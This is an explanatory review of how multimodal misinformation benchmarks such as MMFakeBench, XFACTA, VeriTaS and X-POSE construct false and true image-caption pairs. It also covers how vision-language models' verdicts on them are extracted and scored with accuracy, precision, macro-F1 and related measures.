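In COCO-Counterfactuals, another 2023 dataset, each ordinary photograph and its caption come with a second pair, made up of a slightly changed caption and a picture that an editing model, InstructPix2Pix, has altered to match the new caption. Liu and colleagues made false items by swapping the two captions. For example, if the original photograph showed a dog on a sofa and the altered one showed a cat, the dog would be captioned "a cat on a sofa" and the cat "a dog on a sofa".

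Edited pairs test attention to detail well because the image and text agree on almost everything except the edit. The LVLMs that Liu and colleagues tested did worse on them than on re-paired ones. But edited pairs are much less convincing as examples of misinformation, since few people would spread a household photograph whose caption names the wrong animal.

Editing text can also leave traces in the wording. Older datasets were built by swapping the names of people and places in news articles, and Luo and colleagues did not edit their captions, partly because a model could often detect such swaps from the text alone.

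### Generating pictures and text

Generative models can produce both the image and the text of a false pair. *MiRAGeNews* (Huang, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) started from 6,500 captioned photographs from the *New York Times*. GPT-4 rewrote each caption to be fictional and misleading while keeping all the original names, and the image generator Midjourney produced an image from each new caption. Each Midjourney image has the same proportions as the photograph it replaced, so that its shape would not reveal that it was generated.

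The training and validation sets together have 12,500 pairs. The test set has another 2,500, including 500 made the same way. The other 2,000 use stories from the BBC and CNN and pictures from two different generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The fake captions in the test set still come from GPT-4, so the set is a much better test of detectors on unfamiliar images than on unfamiliar writing.

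In every MiRAGeNews item, the image and text are either both real or both generated. A detector can therefore label an item correctly by recognising either one as machine-made, without checking whether the reported event happened. The label reflects how the item was produced, and it matches truth only because the dataset was built so that generated items are false and real ones are true.

OmniFake, a set of 98,592 pairs by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, mixes real posts with fabricated ones. It has 49,034 real items and 24,726 misleading posts from the Reddit collection Fakeddit, which keep their forum-based labels. The team fabricated the remaining 24,832 or so with a range of tools:

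- In pictures of people, software swapped faces or changed a person's expression, age, lips or eyes.
- In other pictures, an editing model replaced one object, or a generator drew a whole new image from a written description of the original.
- In headlines, a language model either rewrote everything except the names or replaced two or three words.
- Some items combine an image change with a text change, in eight different patterns.

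Eight master's students sorted 600 items into the five OmniFake classes (real, human-made, altered image, altered text, and both) and got 40% right. In a separate check, they mistook 77% of the generated images for real ones. The labels share a weakness with those in MiRAGeNews, because if a generator redraws an ordinary street from an accurate description, the pair counts as fake even when the caption remains true.

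Shen, Oin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, separate falsehood from AI generation by giving each item two labels, one for truth and one for whether it contains generated content. Their dataset, Weibo26, has 15,154 Chinese items from 2024 to 2026, including accurate reports with generated illustrations and accurate texts that a model wrote from real news. Generated content appears in 9,571 items, but only 5,681 items are fake, so at least 3,890 true items contain generated content. A detector that labels every item with signs of AI as fake would get all of these wrong. Three reviewers had to approve each item, and the dataset never includes both a generated item and its original.

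### How Liu and colleagues built MMFakeBench

MMFakeBench combines all of these methods. Of its 11,000 pairs, 30% have false text, 10% have a false image, 30% have a mismatch between image and text, and 30% are real. The three false classes divide into 12 subtypes according to where the text and image come from.

| Class | Pairs | Subtypes | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual distortion | 3,300 | real-world rumour with a news photograph or a generated image; altered Wikipedia sentence with a generated image; ChatGPT rumour with a news photograph or a generated image | PolitiFact, GossipCop, FEVER, ChatGPT, VisualNews, three image generators |
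| Visual distortion | 1,100 | true caption with a Photoshopped image; true caption with a generated image | Fakeddit, MS-COCO, VisualNews, Midjourney |
| Cross-modal distortion | 3,300 | semantic, person and scene mismatch; edited text; edited image | NewsCLIPpings, DGM4, COCO-Counterfactuals |
| Real | 3,300 | none | MS-COCO, Fakeddit, four VisualNews outlets |

For textual distortion, Liu and colleagues started with a rumour and then found a picture to support it. Some of the rumours are real-world political claims and celebrity gossip that fact-checkers had covered. Others come from FEVER, a text-only dataset whose annotators altered statements from Wikipedia by hand. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the rest by inventing a rumour on a given subject, rewriting an existing one, or changing the facts in a true claim.

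For politics and other sensitive subjects, the team reused photographs from VisualNews to avoid creating new and potentially harmful images. They used CLIP to rank the photographs by how well both the picture and its original caption matched the rumour, and chose the best match. For Wikipedia sentences, the ChatGPT rumours derived from them, and milder gossip, they generated images with SDXL, DALL-E 3 or Midjourney V6, chosen at random. Many rumours are too abstract to illustrate, so ChatGPT first added concrete objects and settings to them.

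Ten volunteers selected the altered pictures from Fakeddit's "manipulated content" class, which contains 7,693 entries from the photo-editing contest. They kept 550 (7%) whose edits contradicted the facts rather than changing only the look of the image. The round number suggests a quota, so the other 93% may also include some misleading pictures. Even so, the selection confirms that Fakeddit's label for this class does not reliably indicate whether an image is deceptive.

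The other 550 visual distortions are AI-generated. ChatGPT added a false detail to a true caption, a person checked the new caption, and Midjourney generated an image from it. In one example, the caption is about boats on the Thames, and the picture also shows the Queen's face in the river. This fits the definition of the class, since the text is true and the picture is false, but a reader is unlikely to mistake the picture for a news photograph.

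The mismatches needed the least new work. Liu and colleagues took the re-paired items directly from NewsCLIPpings and the edited ones from DGM4 and COCO-Counterfactuals. For the latter, they used CLIP again to keep only edits that substantially changed the meaning.

The real pairs come from six sources, with 550 pairs from each: MS-COCO (a collection of captioned everyday photographs), Fakeddit, and the four news outlets in VisualNews. The team chose these sources because they also supply material for the false items. The false items also draw on PolitiFact, GossipCop and FEVER, which supply no real pairs.

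Liu and colleagues have not released the code that generates the false items, and they give the data only to verified researchers who sign a usage agreement.

### Whether fabricated items resemble real misinformation

Xiao and colleagues object that synthetic datasets miss the strategies of people who create real misinformation. Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, similarly object that synthetic items miss its language, imagery and cultural references. For example, one real post they collected claimed that a photograph showed a "Muslim congresswoman" training at an Al Qaeda camp. The photograph dates from 1978, and the woman the post was apparently about was born in 1982.

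Whoever wrote that post made up an accusation to fit a picture and used a prejudice to make it spread. Luo and colleagues' method instead starts with a journalist's caption and finds a picture to fit it, so the caption in every false pair correctly described some other photograph. The mismatch is often subtle, but it isn't meant to promote any particular claim.

The mix of errors differs as well. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) examined 66,135 pairs of a post and a Community Note about its image, written between 2021 and 2026. Of the images, 60% were genuine but miscaptioned, 23% were edited and 16% were AI-generated. They assigned these labels with keywords and an LVLM, and a manual check agreed with at least 91% of the labels in each class. A benchmark with realistic proportions would therefore use mostly miscaptioned photographs. Generated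 images arguably deserve more than their share, since they were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as among flagged image posts generally.

The case for fabrication is that its labels are more reliable and the builder controls the type of error. Real posts can be mislabelled. X-POSE, Papadopoulos and colleagues' dataset of posts from X, includes a joke about a politician "frozen" in an ice cube, a reference to the bulletproof screen around him. The dataset labels it misinformation because somebody wrote a corrective note, although 185 of the 192 people who rated the note found it unhelpful. Controlling the type of error also lets testers compare types, which would be difficult with real posts. Of Luo and colleagues' four types, crowdworkers found scene mismatches the easiest and person mismatches the hardest.

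High human error does not by itself show that fakes are realistic, though benchmark builders often present it as evidence that they are. Liu and colleagues, for instance, had 80 people classify items from MMFakeBench, and the participants got 62% wrong. People can make such errors because they are unsure which of four classes an item belongs to or have no search engine, even if the items look nothing like those in their news feeds.

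Comparing the same detectors' scores on synthetic and real items is more informative. X-POSE has 5,704 posts, about half accurate and half misleading. It leaves out edited and generated images, which makes it a fairly close real-world counterpart to NewsCLIPpings. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained several detectors on it and compared the results with those on NewsCLIPpings+, which adds web evidence to NewsCLIPpings. They also tested on VERITE, a set of about 1,000 items from fact-checks.

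| Detector | NewsCLIPpings+ (fabricated) | VERITE (fact-checked claims) | X-POSE (posts from X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRENT (Papadopoulos and colleagues' own) | 92.5 | 79.6 | 63.1 |
| RED-DOT | 90.3 | 76.9 | 61.6 |
| MUSE (compares similarity only) | 90.0 | 80.5 | 53.4 |

The X-POSE scores are macro-F1, which gives the true and false classes equal weight, and guessing would score about 50. The gap of roughly 30 points has several causes besides realism. Web searches for NewsCLIPpings items often return the original article, which reveals the answer and inflates the first column. The detectors also trained on only 4,588 posts in X-POSE, compared with about 71,000 pairs in NewsCLIPpings. Some X-POSE labels are also wrong. TRENT's score rises to 70.8 on the 120 test posts with the most widely approved notes, so better labels close perhaps a quarter of the gap.

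The drop in scores on VERITE is smaller but easier to interpret, because professionals had checked the claims. Excluding two systems that rely on leaked evidence, the detectors compared scored 11 to 18 points lower on VERITE than on NewsCLIPpings+. According to *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025), VERITE is meant partly to test how well models trained on synthetic or loosely labelled data generalise.

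Li and colleagues found a larger drop with their own detector, even though it was trained on both real-world and fabricated fakes. Its accuracy was 82.5% on OmniFake and 52% on 100 newly collected news items. The margin of error for a sample that small is about ten points either way, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but chance alone could not plausibly explain it.

Real items are not always harder. GPT-4o correctly classified 87.1% of a set of 240 XFACTA posts with web search results, though XFACTA's fakes are all clear-cut. Some fabricated text is also hard to detect. Liu and colleagues found that open LVLMs detected hand-altered Wikipedia sentences more often than real-world rumours or ChatGPT's inventions. How a builder selects or makes the items probably matters as much as whether a person posted them. Still, in each of the comparisons between fabricated and real items, a detector's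 score on fabricated data greatly overestimated its performance on real data. Fabricated benchmarks are better for finding which errors a model misses than for predicting how many it will catch on a social network.

### How quickly generated images date

As image generators improve, a benchmark's generated images become easier to detect relative to those people post. Chrysidis and colleagues tested specialised detectors and general-purpose LVLMs, without further training, on 10,866 AI-generated images that users had flagged on X between 2023 and 2025 and an equal number of genuine photographs. Every system recognised a smaller share of the newer generated images than of the older ones.

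| System | Generated images detected, early 2023 | Generated images detected, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialised detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (LVLM) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (LVLM) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

The false-alarm rate on genuine photographs stayed roughly constant, so the systems had not simply become less likely to label pictures fake in general. RINE's overall accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than random guessing. The test could also understate the problem, because it includes only images that someone on X recognised as AI-generated.

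Going by these figures, a specialised detector can lose almost half its ability to spot generated images in under three years. MMFakeBench's pictures come from SDXL, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney V6, and MiRAGeNews trains detectors on the even older Midjourney V5.2. MiRAGeNews's own detector scored above 98 on the pictures and publishers it had trained on but 85 on unfamiliar ones, even though both unfamiliar generators were from the same period as Midjourney V5.2.

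One remedy is to reserve the newest generators for the test set. *Omni-Fake* (2026), which is unrelated to Li and colleagues' OmniFake, does this with pictures from GPT-4o, Ideogram 3.0 and Google's Nano Banana. None of the forgery methods in this test set appears in the main data, so the score estimates how well a detector handles unfamiliar generators. These test pictures will still become outdated as newer generators appear.

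Weibo26 contains news from as late as 2026, but its six image generators all date from 2023 or 2024. It therefore has no images from GPT-4o's image generator, whose release to free users in April 2025 coincided with a rise in the number of AI-generated images that people flagged on X.

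## Finding true examples that match the false ones

Fact-checkers' archives contain many false claims but few true ones, which make up only about 0.3% of the records behind VeriTaS. *MuMiN* (Nielsen and McConville, 2022) links 12,914 fact-checked claims to Twitter discussions, and 95% of the claims are misinformation. Nielsen and McConville suggest that fact-checkers prefer novel claims, which are more often false. A detector that labels every claim false would be 95% accurate on a collection like this.

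The shortage also varies by language, because many fact-checking organisations outside the English-speaking world never write about true claims. Most of the true claims that Geng and colleagues collected for M4FC are in English or Portuguese, and all the Arabic claims are false. A detector trained on these claims as they stand could get many verdicts right just by identifying the language.

Very few true examples are available for training a detector. Papadopoulos and colleagues count 292 true claims in M4FC and 17 supported claims in AVerImaTeC, though the AVerImaTeC count apparently excludes its test set.

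Dataset builders usually add stories from trusted news sources as the true class. Nielsen and McConville did not, because the added stories would differ from the fact-checked claims in more than truth, and they left their dataset unbalanced. Most other builders prefer a balanced test set, even though it can make a detector's precision look better than it would be on a platform where fakes are rare. They therefore need true items that resemble the false ones in everything but truth.

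### Choosing news posts that resemble the fakes

Taking true items from newspapers without matching them to the false ones can make a benchmark much easier than it looks. COSMOS, an earlier test set of 1,700 image-caption pairs, takes its true pairs from news outlets and its false ones from the fact-checking site Snopes. In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on newspaper captions as true examples and misleading Reddit titles as false ones, then tested them on COSMOS. A detector given only the text got 72.6% right, while two versions also given the image got 66.9% and 61.8%.

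The text-only detector was not trained on COSMOS, so it was probably relying partly on a difference it had learned elsewhere between newspaper prose and other writing. But the researchers mainly blame the many false claims in COSMOS that come with pictures that have little to do with them.

Xiao and colleagues also took their true items from news organisations, but matched them to the fakes by topic. They first collected the fake posts, which were harder to find, and then gathered about five times as many real ones. They labelled each post with one of seven topics, such as politics, science or sport, and kept equal numbers of real and fake posts for each topic.

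To match the pictures, Xiao and colleagues next used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. They then used a method called optimal transport to select the real posts whose pictures were distributed most like those in the fake posts.

Optimal transport measures how far one collection of points has to move to become another. Suppose a single number from 0 to 10 describes how much of each picture is filled with people. Three fake posts have the values 2, 3 and 9, and six real candidates have the values 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 8. Choosing the real posts at 4, 5 and 5 gives both groups the same average, but even the best pairing of fake and real posts has a total distance of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, partly because no chosen picture is nearly as crowded as the third fake. Choosing 2, 4 and 8 gives the same average with a total distance of only 0 + 1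 + 1 = 2, so the method selects that group. Real image features have hundreds of numbers per picture, but the method works the same way.

These steps make the two classes similar in broad subject and in the content of the pictures, but do much less to make the writing similar. Two posts about politics can still differ a lot, for example if one is a CNN report on a vote and the other is a rumour about a senator. Every real post still comes from one of four large news organisations.

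The results give some reason to think that the professional headlines on real posts did not help the LVLMs much. Without web evidence, GPT-4o recognised only 50.8% of the real posts in the 240-post development set. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised 78.3% of the real posts and 65% of the fakes.

The researchers also tested their best GPT-4o detector, which uses web evidence, on 1,200 items from Snopes, half of them true. Snopes had judged both the true and the false items, so the label did not depend on who published the item. The detector scored 89.2%, almost the same as its 88.8% on XFACTA. This is reassuring if its web searches did not return Snopes's own articles.

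Neither result applies to a detector trained on XFACTA, which could learn the style of the four outlets. To check for this, a builder could train a simple classifier on the text of the posts alone. If it scored well above 50%, some of the labels could be predicted from the text, because of either the outlets' style or the content of the claims.

Taking true examples from news outlets also affects what "true" means. Xiao and colleagues found that reputable outlets sometimes illustrate a story with a picture of an unrelated event, and labeled these posts real because the outlets did not intend to mislead anyone. When they prompted GPT-4o to reason in several steps, its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8% on fake posts but fell from 98.3% to 91.7% on real posts, partly because it flagged these mismatched pictures. They consider this strictness useful, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

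### Turning false claims into true ones

A fact-check of a miscaptioned picture usually explains what the picture really shows, so a benchmark builder can get both the false caption and a true one from the same article. For VERITE, Papadopoulos and colleagues did this by hand with 338 articles from Snopes and Reuters. One article was about a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge that people had linked to the war in Ukraine in 2022. It explained that the bridge had collapsed in Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020, which gave the team the true caption.

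They then made the two captions as similar in form as possible by deleting words such as "supposedly", rewriting the false caption to follow the grammar of the true one, and starting both with a phrase such as "Photograph showing". Since the same picture appears with both captions, the picture alone can't be used to tell which one is true. But someone has to work through each article by hand, and the false captions lose the wording that people used when they shared them.

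Geng and colleagues automated a similar process because they think news pictures and captions differ too much from real misinformation to serve as true claims. They started with genuine pictures that had circulated with false captions. GPT-4o then combined the real date, place, people and event, as far as these were available in the fact-check, into a caption of at most 30 words. They instructed it to avoid journalistic style and not to add information.

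One of their articles, for example, is about old photographs that people shared as scenes from the Spanish flu pandemic. One photograph shows women wearing plastic face coverings against a snowstorm in 1939, so a true caption would give those details. The balanced version of the test replaces the false claim with a true caption in a random half of the cases for which GPT-4o produced one.

Because the true and false claims come from the same fact-checks, the pictures in both classes are similar in quality, subject and country. Two differences remain that a detector could exploit. Only genuine pictures receive a corrected caption, so manipulated and AI-generated pictures remain almost entirely in the false class. The new captions are also longer, averaging 109 characters against 77 for the real claims, and contain more names, so calling every long caption true would probably do better than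 guessing. Geng and colleagues advise against training on the balanced version for this reason.

They consider the balanced version safe for testing models that have not been trained on it. To check this, they compared English-language F1 scores with and without the generated captions. GPT-4o mini scored 74.9 on the balanced version and 71.9 on the unbalanced one, and the gap was smaller with web evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores differed by at most 2.2 points. These differences are small, but the two versions also contain different proportions of true claims, which affects F1 by itself. Comparing accuracy on generated and original true claims would be a more direct test.

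### Corrected claims in VeriTaS

Rothermel and colleagues made that comparison for VeriTaS, where the last stage of the pipeline, called claim rectification, produces nearly all the true claims. The stage works as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a false claim and the paragraph explaining its main fault, and rewrites the text so that it is true. The picture or video stays the same.
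2. A smaller model checks that the new text fits the picture or video.
3. The smaller model also judges whether anyone would plausibly share the new claim, which means that it must be relevant and not too specific.
4. The four models that scored the original claims score the corrected one in the same way. The pipeline keeps it only if the overall score is above 1/3 and the models broadly agree.

The third step is necessary because the simplest correction is often a denial. For the photograph of the Vietnamese siblings, a model might write that the picture has nothing to do with the earthquake in Nepal. This is true, but people rarely post such denials, and a detector could learn to label every denial as true. "Two siblings in Vietnam" would be a better correction.

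The models wrote about 32,000 corrections. The pipeline dropped 23.1% of them as not worth sharing, another 9.9% because the scoring models disagreed too much, and 0.6% because the overall score was too low. About 17,000 remained, and each replaced the false claim it came from. The released benchmark has 12,453 true claims. About 147 of them are original true claims, which were all the team could use, and the other 99% or so are corrections.

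This method removes more of the differences between true and false examples than the one used for M4FC. A fake picture can end up in the true class if the new text describes it accurately. A language model has also reworded the false claims, so machine-written text is not a sign of truth in VeriTaS. The corrections may still have a style of their own, and Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that some are wordy or unnatural.

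To find out whether this helps models, they compared three-category accuracy on original and corrected claims.

| Model | Original true claims (147) | Corrected true claims (300) | Original false claims (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71.4% | 66.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.4% | 83.7% | 74.7% |

If the models could recognize the corrected claims by their style, they should do better on them than on the original true claims. Both models did about five points worse, a difference small enough to be chance with samples of this size. By the benchmark's main measure, the squared distance between the model's score and the correct one, GPT-5.2 did somewhat better on the corrected claims (0.46 against 0.58, where lower is better). Gemini 3 Pro's error was almost the same on both. This is fairly good evidence that the corrections do not make the test easier for models that have never trained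 on VeriTaS.

It is much weaker evidence about trained detectors, because they learn from the labels which style goes with each class. Rothermel and colleagues leave that question open. A common way to investigate it is a claim-only test, in which a model learns to predict verdicts from the claims alone.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes such a test on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims whose false versions people wrote by hand. A model trained on SciFact's claims alone did much better than guessing, so human editing can also leave traces. A model trained on automatically generated claims scored close to chance on SciFact, but this shows only that the generated claims lacked SciFact's particular traces. To check whether the generated claims had traces of their own, the researchers would also have had to test the model on other generated claims.

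VeriTaS's classes may also differ because some falsehoods are easier to correct than others. If a post gives the wrong year for a real flood, the model only has to change the year. If the whole event is invented, correcting the post may leave nothing that anyone would want to share. Around 36,000 claims reached this stage, and the models wrote corrections for all but about 4,000. Since the benchmark contains 12,453 false claims, many of them are probably claims whose corrections failed. The false class may therefore contain more invented events, and a model could score above chance by rating claims about ordinary-sounding events as true.

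### Taking both classes from the same platform

Builders can avoid both borrowing and rewriting if they can find true and false posts in the same place. For X-POSE, Papadopoulos and colleagues used Community Notes, some of which explain that a post is accurate. They took 2,881 posts marked as factually correct and neither satire nor outdated, and 2,823 misleading posts marked as having factual errors or missing context. The notes for both groups cite trustworthy sources.

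This makes the two classes similar in platform and general style without using machine-written text. The true posts are also useful test cases because somebody thought each one needed a note confirming it. A detector used on a social network will have to classify many true posts that look doubtful, and very few that read like BBC headlines.

The team's checks suggest that no single simple feature determines the label. MUSE, which uses only similarity, scored close to chance. Removing the images lowered the macro-F1 of the team's detector, TRENT, from 63.1 to 57.6, with the text and web evidence still available. Testing a detector on only the text of the posts would be a stricter check.

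The weakness of this method is label quality, because the verdict can come from a single volunteer. To get cleaner labels, the team selected posts whose notes at least 90% of raters found helpful. Removing the images lowered TRENT's score on these posts from 70.8 to 58.3, a much larger drop than on the full test set, so cleaner labels made the contribution of the images easier to see.

Filtering the training data in the same way lowered TRENT's score on the cleanest test posts. It scored 66.4 when trained on only the 1,015 posts that met the 90% threshold, compared with 70.8 when trained on the larger set with less reliable labels.

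## Turning model answers into scores

An LVLM answers in sentences, so to score it a tester has to write a prompt, find the verdict in each of thousands of answers, and choose a formula that reduces the verdicts to one or two numbers. Any of these steps can change a model's score by ten points or more, so two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

### Wording the question

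A prompt for this task usually presents the item, lists the permitted answers and asks for a verdict, with or without reasons. The list of answers matters most for items the model cannot classify with confidence. If the only options are "real" and "fake", the model has to choose one anyway, and models differ in which one they choose more often.

Xiao and colleagues gave 240 XFACTA posts, half of them fake, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash without any web evidence. The two models had almost the same accuracy (70.8% and 71.7%), but going by the percentages they report, GPT-4o called 168 of the posts fake and Gemini called 104. GPT-4o tended to call a post fake when it had nothing to confirm the post, while Gemini tended to call a post real unless the picture and caption visibly clashed.

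Scores also depend on the form of the question. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), a study of video, tests the same models on the same task with several prompt formats. Changing from a "binary" prompt to a "diagnostic" one lowered the macro-F1 of Qwen3.5-27B from 46.7 to 37.2, but raised that of a larger Qwen model from 45.7 to 50.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 62.5 and 63.0 in all three formats tested. Stable scores don't necessarily mean that a model detects fakes well, since a model that answers "real" to everything would also get the same score in every format.

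Breaking the task into smaller questions can change the result even more. Liu and colleagues compared a single four-way question with MMD-Agent, a procedure that has the model check the text, then the image, then whether the two agree, and lets it consult Wikipedia. On the validation set, LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model, had a macro-F1 of 25.7 with the single question and an F1 of zero on altered or generated images. Splitting the task raised the macro-F1 to 36.0, and having the model write out its reasoning and use outside knowledge at each step raised it to 49.9. Time per item rose from about 6 seconds to 49.

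The low score therefore came from the question as well as the model, which is a reason to test several prompts on the validation set and report the spread. Xiao and colleagues tried a related method on posts with web evidence. They gave the model each post in several wordings and had it combine its answers. This raised Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy from 54.8% to 67.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 88.3% to 90%, so small models probably depend more on the wording.

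### Finding the verdict in the answer

Liu and colleagues extract verdicts with regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular wordings. Simple patterns can misread an answer such as "The photograph is real, but the claim about it is fake", which contains both labels. A rule that takes the first label would record "real". A safer method is to tell the model to end with a line such as "Verdict: fake" and read only that line. A second model can also read the answers. It handles unusual phrasing better than regular expressions do but makes its own mistakes, so someone should check a sample by hand.

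Some answers contain no verdict. A model may refuse to judge a claim about a politician, describe the picture and stop, or reach the length limit before giving a conclusion. Liu and colleagues allowed 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer. They record a reply without a valid verdict as a made-up choice "Z" and count it as wrong.

Counting invalid answers as wrong has a large effect on the scores of weak models. Otter, a small open model, gave a readable verdict on only 9.8% of the 1,000 validation items and had an accuracy of 4.1%. It got about 41 of its 98 readable answers right, so its accuracy would have been 42% if invalid answers had been left out. It would then have ranked above LLaVA-1.6-34B, which answered every item and got 40.4% right. The rule makes little difference for stronger models such as GPT-4V, which gave a readable verdict 99.9% of the time.

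When Xiao and colleagues ran MMD-Agent with GPT-4o on XFACTA, they instead left out 284 ambiguous answers and reported 68.2% accuracy on the rest. The test set has 2,160 posts, so about 1,280 answers were correct. Counting the ambiguous answers as wrong would lower the accuracy to about 59%, and counting them all as right would raise it to about 72%. Neither would change the ranking, because the next system in the comparison scored 77.3%.

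Counting invalid answers as wrong is the better default, since a detector that gives no verdict has failed to classify the item. But a refusal and a wrong verdict have different consequences for a user, so a tester should also report how many answers were invalid. Some common scoring programs treat every label that occurs in the answers as a class. In a four-class task, a single "Z" therefore adds a fifth class with an F1 of zero, and the program averages F1 over five classes instead of four.

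### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Most scores come from counting four kinds of outcome for each class. For the class "fake", a true positive (TP) is a fake item that the model calls fake, and a false positive (FP) is a real item that it calls fake. A false negative (FN) is a fake item that it calls something else, and a true negative (TN) is any other item that it does not call fake. The usual measures are:

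- **Accuracy** = correct answers / all items
- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of items the model calls fake that are fake
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of fake items that the model finds
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. A model that labels everything fake has perfect recall but may have poor precision, which would lower its F1.

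With K classes, the tester calculates these measures for each class and then combines them:

- **Macro-F1** = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_K) / K
- **Weighted F1** = the sum over all classes of (items in the class / all items) × F1 of the class

Macro-precision and macro-recall are also unweighted averages of the per-class scores. Macro-recall is also called balanced accuracy. Some papers report micro-F1, which pools the counts from all classes before calculating F1. It equals accuracy when every item has one label and gets one answer.

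MMFakeBench shows why accuracy should be reported alongside other metrics. Its items are 30% real, 30% textual distortion, 10% visual distortion and 30% cross-modal distortion, so a program that always answers "real" would score 30% accuracy.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 30% | 100% | 46.2% |
| Textual distortion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual distortion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
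| Cross-modal distortion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Macro average | 7.5% | 25% | 11.5% |

The program never chooses three of the classes, so their precision is zero divided by zero, which testers conventionally set to zero. The program's accuracy is 30%.

Liu and colleagues report exactly these four figures for VILA-7B, another small open model. Always answering "textual distortion" or always answering "cross-modal distortion" gives the same figures as always answering "real", because each of these classes has 30% of the items. VILA-7B must have been giving one of the fake answers, because its accuracy was 70%, the share of fakes, when Liu and colleagues merged the three kinds of fake into one class. PandaGPT, another small model, also had 30% accuracy with four classes but only 30.6% with two, so it was answering "real" almost every time.

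Macro-precision can be misleading in the same situation. The larger VILA-13B had a macro-precision of 32.5% on the test set, compared with 7.5% for VILA-7B, but almost the same macro-F1 (11.6 against 11.5). A model would gain the same 25 points if it chose one other class a few times and happened to be right each time, because that class's precision of 100% would add 25 points to the average over four classes.

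Weighted F1 gives common classes more influence. With task decomposition, LLaVA-1.6-34B had class F1 scores of 51.1 (real), 37.6 (textual), 61.7 (visual) and 49.2 (cross-modal) on the validation set. Their plain average, the macro-F1, is 49.9, but the weighted F1 is 47.5 because the model's best class, visual, is the smallest. GPT-4V's macro-F1 is 61.6, and its weighted F1 would be 62.4. Switching from macro to weighted F1 therefore widens the gap between the two models from 11.7 points to 14.9. Macro-F1 is usually the better choice if the rarer kinds of fake matter as much as the common ones.

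### A worked example with two classes

GPT-4o's answers on the 240 XFACTA posts show how the measures differ on a balanced set. Without web evidence, it correctly classified 61 of the 120 real posts and 109 of the 120 fake ones.

| | Called fake | Called real |
|---|---|---|
| 120 fake posts | 109 | 11 |
| 120 real posts | 59 | 61 |

Its accuracy is (109 + 61) / 240 = 70.8%. For the class "fake", precision is 109 / 168 = 64.9%, recall is 109 / 120 = 90.8%, and F1 is 75.7%. For the class "real", precision is 61 / 72 = 84.7%, recall is 61 / 120 = 50.8%, and F1 is 63.5%.

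GPT-4o's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two classes, is 69.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's macro-F1 on the same posts works out at 71.5%, almost identical to its accuracy, because it was about equally good on both classes. A paper that reported only the F1 of the fake class would reverse the ranking, with GPT-4o at 75.7% and Gemini at 69.6%.

Some researchers calculate "macro-F1" differently. They average precision and recall separately over the classes, then take the F1 of the two averages. For GPT-4o, the averages are 74.8% for precision and 70.8% for recall, which gives a "macro-F1" of 72.8%. The 3.2-point difference comes entirely from the formula.

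The gap can be much bigger when a model rarely predicts some classes. LLaVA-1.6-34B's score of 25.7 on the four-class validation set would be 38.4 under this alternative formula. Liu and colleagues averaged the class F1 scores, as one can confirm from the precision and recall they also publish. Other papers are harder to check, but in two-class results the average of the two class F1 scores can never be higher than accuracy. A reported two-class F1 above accuracy must therefore be something else, such as the F1 of the fake class or the F1 of averaged precision and recall.

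A few metrics avoid some of these problems. *MOMENTA* (2026), which describes a trained detector, reports seven metrics, including the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and the area under the curve (AUC). MCC is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels, so guessing scores about 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. GPT-4o's 240 answers have an MCC of 0.45.

AUC applies to detectors that give each item a number instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real one. Such a detector needs a threshold to produce verdicts, and MOMENTA uses one chosen on each benchmark's validation data. An LVLM that answers "real" or "fake" has no adjustable threshold, although a tester can ask it for a rating.

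### How the share of fakes changes the score

Half of XFACTA's posts are fake, whereas a social network has far more real posts than fake ones. If 5% of 10,000 posts were fake and GPT-4o made errors at the same rates as before, it would find about 454 of the 500 fakes but also flag about 4,671 of the 9,500 real posts. Only 454 of its 5,125 flags would be correct, so its precision on "fake" would fall from 65% to about 9%.

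| Share of fakes | Precision on "fake" | F1 on "fake" | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9% | 16.1% | 52.8% | 41.7% | 70.8% |
| 50% (XFACTA) | 64.9% | 75.7% | 70.8% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| 70% (MMFakeBench's share) | 81.2% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its precision, F1 and accuracy depend on the mix of items, so comparing them between XFACTA and MMFakeBench would be wrong. Macro-recall does not change, because it depends only on how well the detector does within each class.

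Accuracy is especially unhelpful when fakes are rare, since a program that called every post real would score 95% in the first row. For half of GPT-4o's flags to be correct at that mix, it could wrongly flag at most 4.8% of real posts, but it flagged 49%. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged fewer real posts, so its precision would be higher, about 14%, but still too low for automatic removal.

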